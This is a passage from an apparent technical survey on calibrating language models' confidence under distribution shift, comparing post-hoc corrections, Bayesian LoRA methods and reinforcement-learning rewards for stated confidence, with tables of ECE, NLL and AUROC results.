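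Label smoothing did the reverse, making RoBERTa's calibration on SWAG five times worse but lowering its ECE on HellaSwag to 2.14%, again not far above the level expected from noise. A general drop in confidence of about ten points would explain both results, since it would make a calibrated model ten points underconfident but leave a model that was 12 points overconfident only two points off. If so, label smoothing did well on HellaSwag because the drop happened to be about the size of the model's overconfidence there. It should then worsen calibration where the shift causes little overconfidence, and on MNLI it did raise RoBERTa's ECE, from 3.62% to 4.50%.

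Desai and Durrett also calculated the best temperature for each dataset, using the shifted labels only for this diagnosis. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, so a correction fitted to one suited the other. The best temperature rose from 1.39 on QQP to 2.79 on TwitterPPDB, and from 1.10 on SWAG to 2.77 on HellaSwag. Desai and Durrett suggest that it may rise with the degree of shift.

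A fall in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the best temperature rises. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 12 points from SNLI to MNLI, where the best temperature barely changed, but by only 4 points from QQP to TwitterPPDB, where the best temperature doubled. A team that saw only the small fall in accuracy on TwitterPPDB might wrongly conclude that the temperature chosen for QQP still worked.

Pretraining affected calibration on HellaSwag more than temperature scaling did. Two older networks without pretraining had ECEs of 19.57% and 40.37% on HellaSwag, compared with about 12% for BERT and RoBERTa.

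### Averaging over many versions of the model

Temperature scaling divides the logits for every question by the same number. Bayesian methods instead average the predictions of many versions of the model that all fit the fine-tuning data reasonably well. This is meant to lower confidence mainly on questions where the data don't determine the right answer.

Suppose three versions of a model give option A probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 on a familiar question. Their average is 0.97. On an unfamiliar question, they might give it 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, and the average falls to 0.70, even though two of the three are very confident. Averaging helps only if the versions disagree more on questions they tend to get wrong.

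Storing many complete copies of a large model would be too expensive, so these methods vary only a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way trains about 6 million weights.

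Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned add-on and estimates how far each weight could move without fitting the training data much worse. In the simplest case, with one weight, the variance is

variance = 1 / (curvature + λ)

Curvature measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weight moves, and λ keeps the variance finite when the data give little information. If λ is 1, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5. For 6 million weights, the full curvature would be a table with 6 million rows and 6 million columns, so the method approximates it with much smaller blocks. It then calculates how uncertainty in the weights affects the option scores, draws random scores accordingly, and averages the resulting probabilities.

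BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead. Each weight in A has a mean and a spread, and every training step draws the weight's value at random from that distribution. The training objective rewards right answers and penalises means and spreads that are far from a standard starting distribution. Samplawski and colleagues tested the model by running it ten times per question with different draws and averaging the probabilities.

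### Laplace-LoRA from OpenBookQA to law

Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with standard fine-tuning on the ladder of test sets that starts at OpenBookQA. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Test set | Standard fine-tuning | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 8.8 |
| MMLU health | 34.2 | 17.9 |
| MMLU computer science | 34.2 | 15.8 |
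| MMLU engineering | 38.4 | 25.5 |
| MMLU law | 35.2 | 24.7 |

ECE was about the same on ARC-Easy as on OpenBookQA under both methods, and was higher only on the harder sets. Laplace-LoRA reduced it on every set, but ECE was still 25% on law, where the model was right 37% of the time. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on law was about 62%.

Standard fine-tuning is a weak baseline, since a developer can add temperature scaling to it with little extra work. Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling on familiar questions from six datasets. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of the six and the lower NLL on all six, but the NLL difference was never more than 0.05. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was 3.5%, against 7.2% for temperature scaling. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better, with 4.6% against 7.5%.

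### A fairer opponent under shift

Samplawski and colleagues also tested temperature scaling under distribution shift. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on OpenBookQA and tested them on five subjects from a version of MMLU with many faulty questions corrected. They set the temperature using OpenBookQA's validation questions. Each cell for the 8-billion-parameter model gives ECE in percent, then NLL.

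| Test set | No correction | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5.6, 0.35 | 3.3, 0.22 | 7.1, 0.25 | 3.3, 0.22 |
| Biology | 11.6, 0.56 | 8.2, 0.39 | 11.9, 0.41 | 5.0, 0.34 |
| Chemistry | 18.2, 1.06 | 11.6, 0.71 | 9.8, 0.78 | 13.9, 0.85 |
| Computer science | 22.4, 1.23 | 13.1, 0.76 | 9.8, 0.84 | 16.6, 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 25.6, 1.64 | 13.4, 1.03 | 13.6, 1.04 | 16.8, 1.12 |
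| Physics | 31.0, 1.69 | 16.9, 0.97 | 12.1, 0.99 | 22.3, 1.22 |

A single number fitted to elementary science removed 29% to 48% of the ECE on all five MMLU subjects and beat BLoB on four of them. Across the three larger models, it beat BLoB in 14 of 15 comparisons on ECE and 14 of 15 on NLL. BLoB did better on most subjects only with the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

The NLL figures deserve more weight than the ECEs here. Each subject in this version of MMLU has only about 100 questions, so even a calibrated model would have an ECE of around 10%. Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on three of the five subjects, but a higher NLL on all five.

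Temperature scaling helped on distant subjects here but not on HellaSwag, probably because fine-tuning had already made the Qwen3 model overconfident on OpenBookQA, where correction cut its NLL by more than a third. A temperature that removes overconfidence on the fitting data also removes some elsewhere, but it can't correct overconfidence that is absent from the fitting data. RoBERTa was almost calibrated on SWAG, so its fitted temperature was close to 1 and did little on any set.

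Some of Laplace-LoRA's low ECEs under shift may have the same cause as label smoothing's success on HellaSwag. A method that lowers confidence too much on easy questions can look well calibrated on hard ones. After fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge with Laplace-LoRA, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 88% of that dataset's questions correctly but had an ECE of 43%. Overconfidence could account for at most 12 of those 43 points, so the model was severely underconfident. However, Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and those settings may not have suited Qwen3.

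The methods' computational demands also depend on which resource is measured and at what stage. Yang and colleagues found that estimating the curvature added 1% to 5% to memory use during fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues found that, while the models answered questions, Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than any other method and scaled poorly with model size. BLoB needed little extra memory, but its ten passes made it much slower than a single pass with a temperature.

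*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later variant that places the uncertainty in an even smaller matrix and needs only about 20% more resources to train. It lowered ECE by up to 84% and NLL by up to 76%. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which may account for part of the gain if the comparison models were trained without it.

### Little room for fine-tuning to help

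Averaging over versions of an add-on can matter only if the add-on has learned something. Samplawski and colleagues call the improvement available from fine-tuning a dataset's "headroom", and found almost none on several standard benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 91.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly before fine-tuning and 91.8% after it. ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ showed the same pattern. On such data, Bayesian fine-tuning mostly adjusts confidence, and it takes a lot of compute to do so, while temperature scaling can do the same with almost none.

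Fine-tuning on WinoGrande's small training set of 640 questions raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, but the model's probabilities got worse, with negative log-likelihood (NLL) rising from 1.66 to 2.61. WinoGrande's nested training sets show how the benefit of Bayesian methods changes with the amount of data. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percent for the same model on familiar test questions.

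| Training questions | No correction | Temperature scaling | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| 640 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| 2,558 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| 10,234 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

BLoB's advantage over uncorrected fine-tuning is large with little training data and almost disappears with 10,234 training questions. Its advantage over temperature scaling is much smaller, and temperature scaling has the lower NLL with 160 or 640 training questions. But temperature scaling could use 30,164 labelled validation questions, which a team that had them would use for training instead. When labelled questions are scarce, a Bayesian method can train on all of them, so the case for it is stronger than the table suggests.

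Another strange result is that temperature scaling left an ECE of 13% on questions that were supposed to be familiar. With 1,267 test questions, noise accounts for only about three percentage points of that error. Yang and colleagues found almost the same error, 12.8%, for Llama 2 after training on the small WinoGrande set. Both studies fitted the temperature on questions from WinoGrande's training files and tested it on the public evaluation set. If the training-file questions are easier, the fitted temperature is too low, and the "familiar" test already contains a distribution shift.

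### Building the correction into training

Two methods from 2026 change how the model is trained. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, argue that a finished model may have no single temperature that suits every source, but that a model could be trained to have one. Their method, CALM, has two levels. The lower level trains the model to answer correctly. The upper level adjusts temperature-like numbers, with a separate multiplier and offset for each token in the vocabulary, so that the model spreads its probability more evenly on held-out questions. The upper level doesn't need the answers to those questions.

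Spreading the probabilities lowers confidence, and that goal sets no limit on how far confidence can fall. The only limit comes from the lower level, which requires accurate answers. Replacing the two levels with one fixed penalty gave a higher ECE on all four models in the shifted multiple-choice test.

To test under distribution shift, Jin and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. For the familiar test, they trained and fitted on questions from the same multiple-choice collection. The figures are ECE in percent.

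| Model | Shifted: none | Shifted: temperature | Shifted: CALM | Familiar: temperature | Familiar: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 25.3 |

Temperature scaling performed best on all four models when the fitting data matched the test data, and CALM performed best on three of the four when the data did not match. For Llama 3.1 and Vicuna, a temperature fitted on mismatched data was worse than no correction. This is a severe test because it applies a temperature fitted on general instructions to four-option exams.

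CALM improved mean ECE on all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% in the shifted test. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept more than 80% of the original accuracy, a lenient threshold that allowed this loss. The Llama model lost only 2.4 points on the shifted test, but its average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and the two ARC sets fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. Both models were better calibrated after training on Alpaca than after training on the same kind of question as the test, which is hard to explain as robustness to shift. Their results also varied more across repeated runs than those of the other two models.

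CALM also improved calibration on free-text answers, lowering average ECE from 8.5% to 6.7% when models were trained on PopQA's factual questions and tested on TriviaQA. Confidence was the agreement among sampled answers grouped by meaning. In the same test, label smoothing gave an average ECE of 65%, and 100% for Vicuna, which is possible only if the model's sampled answers agree completely and are wrong. Label smoothing's success on HellaSwag is therefore no evidence that it suits models that write free text.

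The second method is based on the observation that calibration is often best early in training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge and found that ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the early version of the model and penalises departures from its probabilities as training continues.

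The effect resembles label smoothing with a different target for each question. If the early version gives the right option a probability q and the penalty has weight α, the training loss is lowest when that probability is

p = (1 + αq) / (1 + α)

With α = 1, a question that the early version gives a probability of 0.70 gets a target of 0.85, and one that it gives 0.99 gets a target of 0.995. Ordinary label smoothing would set both targets to 0.9. A second penalty does something similar with the early version's internal features, measuring how close each question's features are to the average for each answer class.

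This refinement is sensible because it lowers confidence mainly on questions that were hard for the model. But the early version's uncertainty is about the training questions and may not carry over to new subjects. On out-of-distribution data, Xie and colleagues measured how well the model detects unfamiliar inputs, which is different from calibration.

### A correction that needs no answer key

The methods so far need some labelled answers. Zollo and colleagues avoid this need with BASC, which fits a correction to the agreement between two sampled answers. If a model gives an answer with probability p, a second sample will match it with probability p. One pair gives little information about a question, but many pairs show how often the two answers agree at each confidence score. The correction maps each score to that rate.

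This method uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, so the corrected confidence is calibrated only if the agreement rate equals the accuracy at each score. The two differ when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Any guarantee that the corrected confidence matches the agreement rate holds only for questions from the same source as those used to fit the correction. Under distribution shift, the corrected confidence can stop matching the agreement rate, and the agreement rate can stop matching accuracy.

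Suppose that on familiar questions, answers with a raw score of 0.9 agree with a second sampled answer 85% of the time and are correct 85% of the time. On new questions, answers with the same score agree 70% of the time and are correct 55% of the time. The old correction still gives 0.85, which is 30 points too high. Refitting it on pairs of answers sampled from the new questions lowers this to 0.70 without any labels. The remaining 15 points come from the model repeating wrong answers, and measuring that error requires labelled questions. Refitting is worthwhile when labels are missing, but any guarantee that assumes agreement matches correctness still needs checking.

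### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mostly on which numbers the model supplies and how many labelled questions are available.

| Situation | First correction to try |
|---|---|
| Option scores and a few hundred spare labelled questions | Temperature scaling |
| Stated confidence only, with thousands of labelled answers | Isotonic regression |
| Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions, none to spare | BLoB or another Bayesian add-on |
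| Many questions from the new source, but no answer key | Agreement between pairs of samples |

Temperature scaling is the right baseline for more elaborate methods, and Samplawski and colleagues reach the same conclusion for teams that mainly want a calibrated classifier. Label smoothing and CALM are harder to recommend as defaults. They can help when the new questions are much harder, but they can also worsen calibration on familiar questions or reduce accuracy, and a developer cannot remove them after training as easily as a temperature.

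These corrections can do little when a model's confidence fails to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. On two-option questions, temperature scaling does not change AUROC.

### What to recheck when the inputs change

1. **Label a random sample of the new questions.** Compute accuracy and the signed confidence gap with the correction in place. A sample of 200 could miss a small drift but would easily reveal the 34-point error in the opening example.

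2. **Repeat the calculation without the correction.** The old correction may now do harm, as it did for Llama 3.1. Compare the Brier score or NLL as well as ECE, which sampling noise inflates in a small sample.

3. **Find the temperature that fits the new sample best.** A move from 1.16 to 1.25, as between SNLI and MNLI, needs no action. A move from 1.10 to 2.77 means the old correction has stopped working. If the sample is used to fit a new temperature, test the result on other labelled questions.

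4. **Check AUROC.** If it has fallen close to 0.5, no new temperature will make the confidence numbers useful for choosing which answers to trust. People should then check more of the answers until the model itself improves.

5. **Refit after changes to the system.** A new model version, a reworded prompt, a different number of options or a longer reasoning budget can change the raw scores even when the questions stay the same.

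6. **Keep sources apart where possible.** If the system can tell product questions from legal ones, it can use a separate temperature for each. A single temperature for both would repeat the compromise in the opening example, with confidence too low on the easier source and too high on the harder one.

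## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training can teach a model to state better confidence numbers, whereas a correction changes a number after the model has produced it. Most recent training methods use reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the responses, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the model learns about confidence depends on whether the score takes confidence into account.

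### Why a reward for right answers is not enough

The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model adds "99% confident" or "5% confident", so the reward gives no incentive to report doubt. Stated confidence can also rise during training, because the update makes every token in a rewarded response more likely. If right answers come with high confidence slightly more often, high numbers may become more common across all answers.

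*CALIBER* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA-Diamond's science questions rose from 0.419 to 0.609 after training on mathematics with this reward. The trained model answered 38.6% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.614, so the trained model evidently stated almost 100% confidence on nearly every question.

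Damani and colleagues changed the reward in 2025. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence c:

reward = z − (c − z)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as for the Brier score. Therefore

expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p)
= p² − (c − p)²

The last term is 0 only when c = p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being correct. If p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.60 and 0.24 for stating 0.95.

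The p² term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the z in the reward, the best expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is 0 both when p is 1 and when p is 0. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would then get the highest possible reward. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, tested a reward of this kind on Llama 3.2 3B. Accuracy on questions similar to those in the training set fell from 37% to 13%, whereas RLCR raised it to 43%.

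### RLCR outside its training data

The results here come from later groups that re-ran RLCR as a baseline for their own methods and may not have tuned it as carefully as its creators would. Two of these groups trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. *CALIBER* used Cohere's Command R7B, and *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off.

| Model | Test set | ECE, before → after RLCR | AUROC, before → after RLCR |
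|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Mathematics like the training set | 0.208 → 0.092 | 0.644 → 0.753 |
| Command R7B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.419 → 0.149 | 0.584 → 0.601 |
| Command R7B | TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.161 | 0.763 → 0.814 |
| Command R7B | SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.546 | 0.592 → 0.655 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC, competition mathematics | 0.338 → 0.080 | 0.651 → 0.866 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.735 → 0.599 | 0.563 → 0.691 |
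| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.873 → 0.730 | 0.624 → 0.658 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 0.906 → 0.768 | 0.564 → 0.591 |

Both metrics improved on every set, so some of what the models learned carried over. But much overconfidence remained on factual questions. After training, Command R7B answered about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly but stated a mean confidence of about 60%.

Calibration transferred better from factual questions to mathematics than the reverse. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RLCR on factual questions and tested it on the 500 mathematics problems of Math500. Its ECE was 0.114, compared with 0.158 for a version trained on mathematics. Small models get most factual questions wrong, so training on these questions may give them more practice at stating low confidence. However, the version trained on factual questions solved 80% of the problems, while the version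 trained on mathematics solved 89%.

Improving calibration can also reduce accuracy. For the 30-billion-parameter model in *CALIBER*, RLCR lowered ECE on GPQA-Diamond from 0.248 to 0.130, but accuracy fell from 54% to 43%. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 60%.

### Why confidence stays bunched at a few values

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, by Wang and colleagues, traces part of the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three models. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it clustered at a few high values for both wrong and right answers.

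Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 on 98% of tries and 0.30 on the other 2%. In a group of eight responses, the chance that none states 0.30 is 0.98⁸, or 85%. Most groups therefore contain no evidence that stating 0.30 would have received a higher reward.

The average update is weak too. Let π_i be the probability that the model states value i, u_i the expected reward for stating it, and J the average of u_i weighted by π_i. The gradient for that value's raw score is

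π_i × (u_i − J)

In the example, counting only the confidence part of the reward, u is −0.21 for 0.30 and −0.63 for 0.95. The push towards 0.30 is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as strong. Rare values can still become more common with enough training, but Wang and colleagues found that confidence stayed concentrated throughout their 160-step runs.

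A model that usually states one of a few confidence values can lower its ECE just by moving those values closer to its overall accuracy. Like the earlier model that always states 0.74, it looks calibrated without having learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC does not improve.

CoCA-lite, a baseline in *CALIBER*, comes close to this. It trains the model to state its confidence before reasoning and to match that confidence to the share of sampled answers that are right. The last column below gives the 30-billion-parameter model's mean confidence, inferred from accuracy and ECE by assuming that the calibration error had the same direction at every confidence level.

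| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training set | 82.8% | 0.023 | 80.5% |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 80.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 0.190 | 80.4% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 80.5% |

The model seems to have learned to give a confidence of about 80% regardless of the question. Its AUROC of 0.508 on the familiar mathematics would have shown this before any test under shift.

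In the runs by Wang and colleagues, RLCR and two related methods lowered ECE during training from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On the final benchmarks, RLCR had a higher AUROC than the untrained model, by 0.10 on mathematics and 0.04 on the other benchmarks. The difference may arise because the training runs kept only questions that had both right and wrong responses. The benchmarks also include questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and a model can raise its AUROC on those by being more confident on easier questions.

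The same RLCR model adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Wang and colleagues report that between Math500 and the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% to 51.75%, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. Together with the ECEs on the two sets, these figures imply that the model was about 7 points underconfident on Math500 and about 22 points overconfident on MinervaMath.

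### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and compute q, the share that are right.
2. Give each response a target confidence of 0.5q + 0.5z. If q is 0.4, right answers get 0.7 and wrong ones get 0.2, and the average is still 0.4.
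3. Choose equal numbers of responses for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to write the target confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

The table compares RLCR alone with CalibSFT followed by RLCR, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The first two rows are averages.

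| Test sets | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mathematics sets | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 |
| Eight other sets | 44.0% → 45.7% | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| MinervaMath | 51.8% → 51.9% | 0.231 → 0.120 | 0.616 → 0.730 |

The new ECEs imply that mean confidence now drops by at least 22 points from Math500 to MinervaMath, compared with 9.7 before. On the eight non-mathematics datasets, calibration improved much more than ranking did, but large calibration errors remained. On WebQuestions, for example, ECE fell from 0.561 but was still 0.363.

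CalibSFT doesn't work well without RLCR, the reinforcement learning that follows it. By itself, it lowered AUROC outside mathematics from 0.657 to 0.612 and raised ECE on GSM8K's grade-school math problems from 0.034 to 0.306. The model got 95% of those problems right, so an ECE that high means it had become severely underconfident. Adding RLCR brought ECE on GSM8K back down to 0.028.

Wang and colleagues also applied CalibSFT before training with four other reinforcement learning methods. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test set, and average ECE and AUROC improved for all five methods. CalibSFT requires about 1.8 million sampled responses and 180 extra training steps, which the models trained without it did not receive.

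### Separate reports before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* asks for confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model can estimate only its chance of solving the question, so the target is the share of right answers among several responses. After answering, the target is whether this particular answer is right. If c₁ and c₂ are the two reports and s is the share right, the reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, is

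z + [1 − (c₁ − s)²] + [1 − (c₂ − z)²]

The first report was hard to train alongside the rest. Its target is the same for every response to a question, so when the reports also vary little, their rewards hardly differ. The other rewards then dominate the update. Early estimates collapsed to a few values, much as Wang and colleagues found with RLCR. The remedy was to train the first report alone for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

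Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC, for the confidence stated after answering. COREA-lite is a simplified version of an earlier method. It also has the model state its confidence after answering, but uses the share of correct answers as the target.

| Model | Test set | RLCR | COREA-lite | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.149, 0.601 | 0.218, 0.622 | 0.093, 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.161, 0.814 | 0.121, 0.840 | 0.082, 0.809 |
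| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.546, 0.655 | 0.464, 0.657 | 0.296, 0.669 |
| 30B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.130, 0.618 | 0.090, 0.733 | 0.025, 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.144, 0.808 | 0.183, 0.868 | 0.111, 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.437, 0.670 | 0.492, 0.683 | 0.399, 0.673 |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in every row, but the highest AUROC in only one. It mainly improves the overall level of confidence. On SimpleQA, the smaller model trained with CALIBER was right only 5% of the time but had a mean confidence of about 35%, compared with about 60% under RLCR. Another baseline, DCPO-lite, had a lower ECE than CALIBER on SimpleQA at 30B (0.374), but its AUROC was only 0.599.

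A control experiment swapped the two targets. At 7B, this raised ECE from 0.093 to 0.123 on GPQA-Diamond, from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. The choice of target for each report therefore matters, and asking twice is not enough by itself. On the familiar mathematics, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE (0.024 against 0.028), so the benefit of the original targets would not have appeared in a test without distribution shift.

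### Common-sense questions

Few of these studies include common-sense benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested their method, C3RL, on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA after training on mathematics, science and logic. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10. Its reward rises by 0.1 if it is right with confidence above 5 or wrong with confidence of 5 or below, and falls by 0.1 otherwise. The reward also rises by 0.5 for a right answer to a question the original model always missed, and falls by 0.5 for a wrong answer to one it always got right.

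If an answer has probability p of being right, the confidence part of the reward averages 0.1 × (2p − 1) when the stated confidence is above the threshold of 5 and 0.1 × (1 − 2p) when it is below. The model therefore earns more by stating a confidence above 5 when p is over one half and below 5 when p is under one half. But 6 and 10 earn the same, so the reward does not train the model to state 90% only when it is right 90% of the time.

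| Training reward | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA AUROC | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 72.5% | 0.721 | 49.6% | 0.331 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.604 | 60.3% | 0.359 |
| C3RL | 78.5% | 0.608 | 64.3% | 0.356 |

Yang and colleagues also report that C3RL had a lower ECE than RLCR on CommonsenseQA and the best AUROC of the three methods on StrategyQA, but all three had poor results on StrategyQA. C3RL's accuracy and ECE on that benchmark add up to almost 100%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence was close to 100% even though it got a third of the yes-or-no questions wrong. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it can't show whether any of the training improved confidence estimates on common-sense questions.

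Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, do include one. Their method asks for confidence in the reasoning, r, as well as in the answer, c. From RLCR's reward it subtracts 0.4 × (c − r)² when the answer is right and 0.15 × r² when it is wrong. This slightly changes the best report. If both numbers rest on the same information, the expected reward is highest at

c = p / (1 + k), where k = ab / (a + b), a = 0.4p and b = 0.15(1 − p)

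For p = 0.50, that gives 0.47. The reward therefore favours underconfidence of less than three percentage points, which may help when distribution shift causes overconfidence.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with either RLCR or RL-ARC. Averaged over StrategyQA, GPQA and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, ECE was 0.43 before training, 0.16 with RLCR and 0.14 with RL-ARC. AUROC was 0.55, 0.53 and 0.54 respectively. Both methods made the model less overconfident, but neither improved how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

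A control experiment by Lee and Lee supports this reading. They shuffled RL-ARC's confidence numbers among the answers, which kept the distribution of the numbers but removed most of their link to particular answers. Average ECE over six unfamiliar sets rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's 0.20 and far below the untrained model's 0.49. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from stating lower confidence in general. The newer Qwen3-8B did gain some discrimination, and its AUROC on the same six sets rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

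### Training on the new questions without their answers

Zhang and colleagues propose test-time calibration learning, which trains the model directly on the unfamiliar questions. The model writes 32 responses to each question. The method treats the most common answer as correct and sets the target confidence for any answer to the share of responses that give it. To keep the model from reinforcing its latest guesses, the targets come from a stored record of earlier answers, which moves only 1% towards the newest results after each pass through the data.

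Applied to the Qwen3-8B model that RLCR had trained on mathematics, the method lowered ECE on Natural Questions from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised AUROC from 0.658 to 0.863. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.599 to 0.426. Using shares as targets was important. When both parts of the reward instead treated the majority answer as certainly correct, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.836 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.155 for the full method.

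Like other uses of sampling agreement, the method can reinforce wrong answers. If 28 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer, it trains the model to give that answer more often and to state a confidence of 0.875. Zhang and colleagues prove that their confidence objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's share of the responses and its true chance of being right, so the guarantee is weak when agreement and correctness diverge.

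They also trained and tested on the same questions. The results show that the model can adapt to a known set of questions. Even though the training uses no answer key, a separate test set would be needed to support a claim about new questions from the same source.

### Why the methods cannot yet be ranked

| Method | Target for stated confidence | Needs answers to the training questions? | Common-sense tests of confidence |
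|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Whether this answer is right | Yes | CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, in re-runs |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | A mix of this answer's correctness and the share right, then the later method's target | Yes | None |
| CALIBER | The share right before reasoning, this answer's correctness after it | Yes | None |
| C3RL | The correct side of a threshold | Yes | CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA |
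| RL-ARC | This answer's correctness, with a link to confidence in the reasoning | Yes | StrategyQA |
| Test-time calibration learning | The share of responses that agree | No | None |

Results can differ widely between studies, even for the same model and benchmark. Before any confidence training, Qwen3-8B answered 24% of TriviaQA questions correctly in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 55% in tests by Wang and colleagues. Differences in thinking mode, question samples or grading could explain this. After RLCR training, the model's ECE was 0.599 in the first study and 0.233 in the second. That difference is larger than most of the gains that new methods report over RLCR.

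The ranking of methods also changes with the model. Yang and colleagues found that C3RL had a lower average ECE than RLCR on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.107 against 0.163), but a higher one on Llama 3.2 3B (0.159 against 0.112). When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with C3RL, the model's ECE outside mathematics was 0.480, slightly worse than the 0.469 it had before that training.

The papers also bin answers differently when computing ECE. Wang and colleagues use ten bins, as do Lee and Lee. The formula in Yang and colleagues puts 20 answers in each bin, so adding questions adds bins without reducing the noise in each one. Under that formula, a perfectly calibrated model with 64% accuracy would average an ECE of about 0.09. The baselines in *CALIBER* whose names end in "-lite" omit parts of the original methods to make the comparison fairer, so their scores do not show how well the full methods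 perform.

Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons between studies. All five groups found that RLCR lowered average ECE on unfamiliar sets compared with the model before training, so this is the best-supported result. Determining whether CalibSFT, CALIBER or RL-ARC improves on RLCR the most would require training all of them from the same model on the same questions.

### Judging a claim that trained confidence generalises

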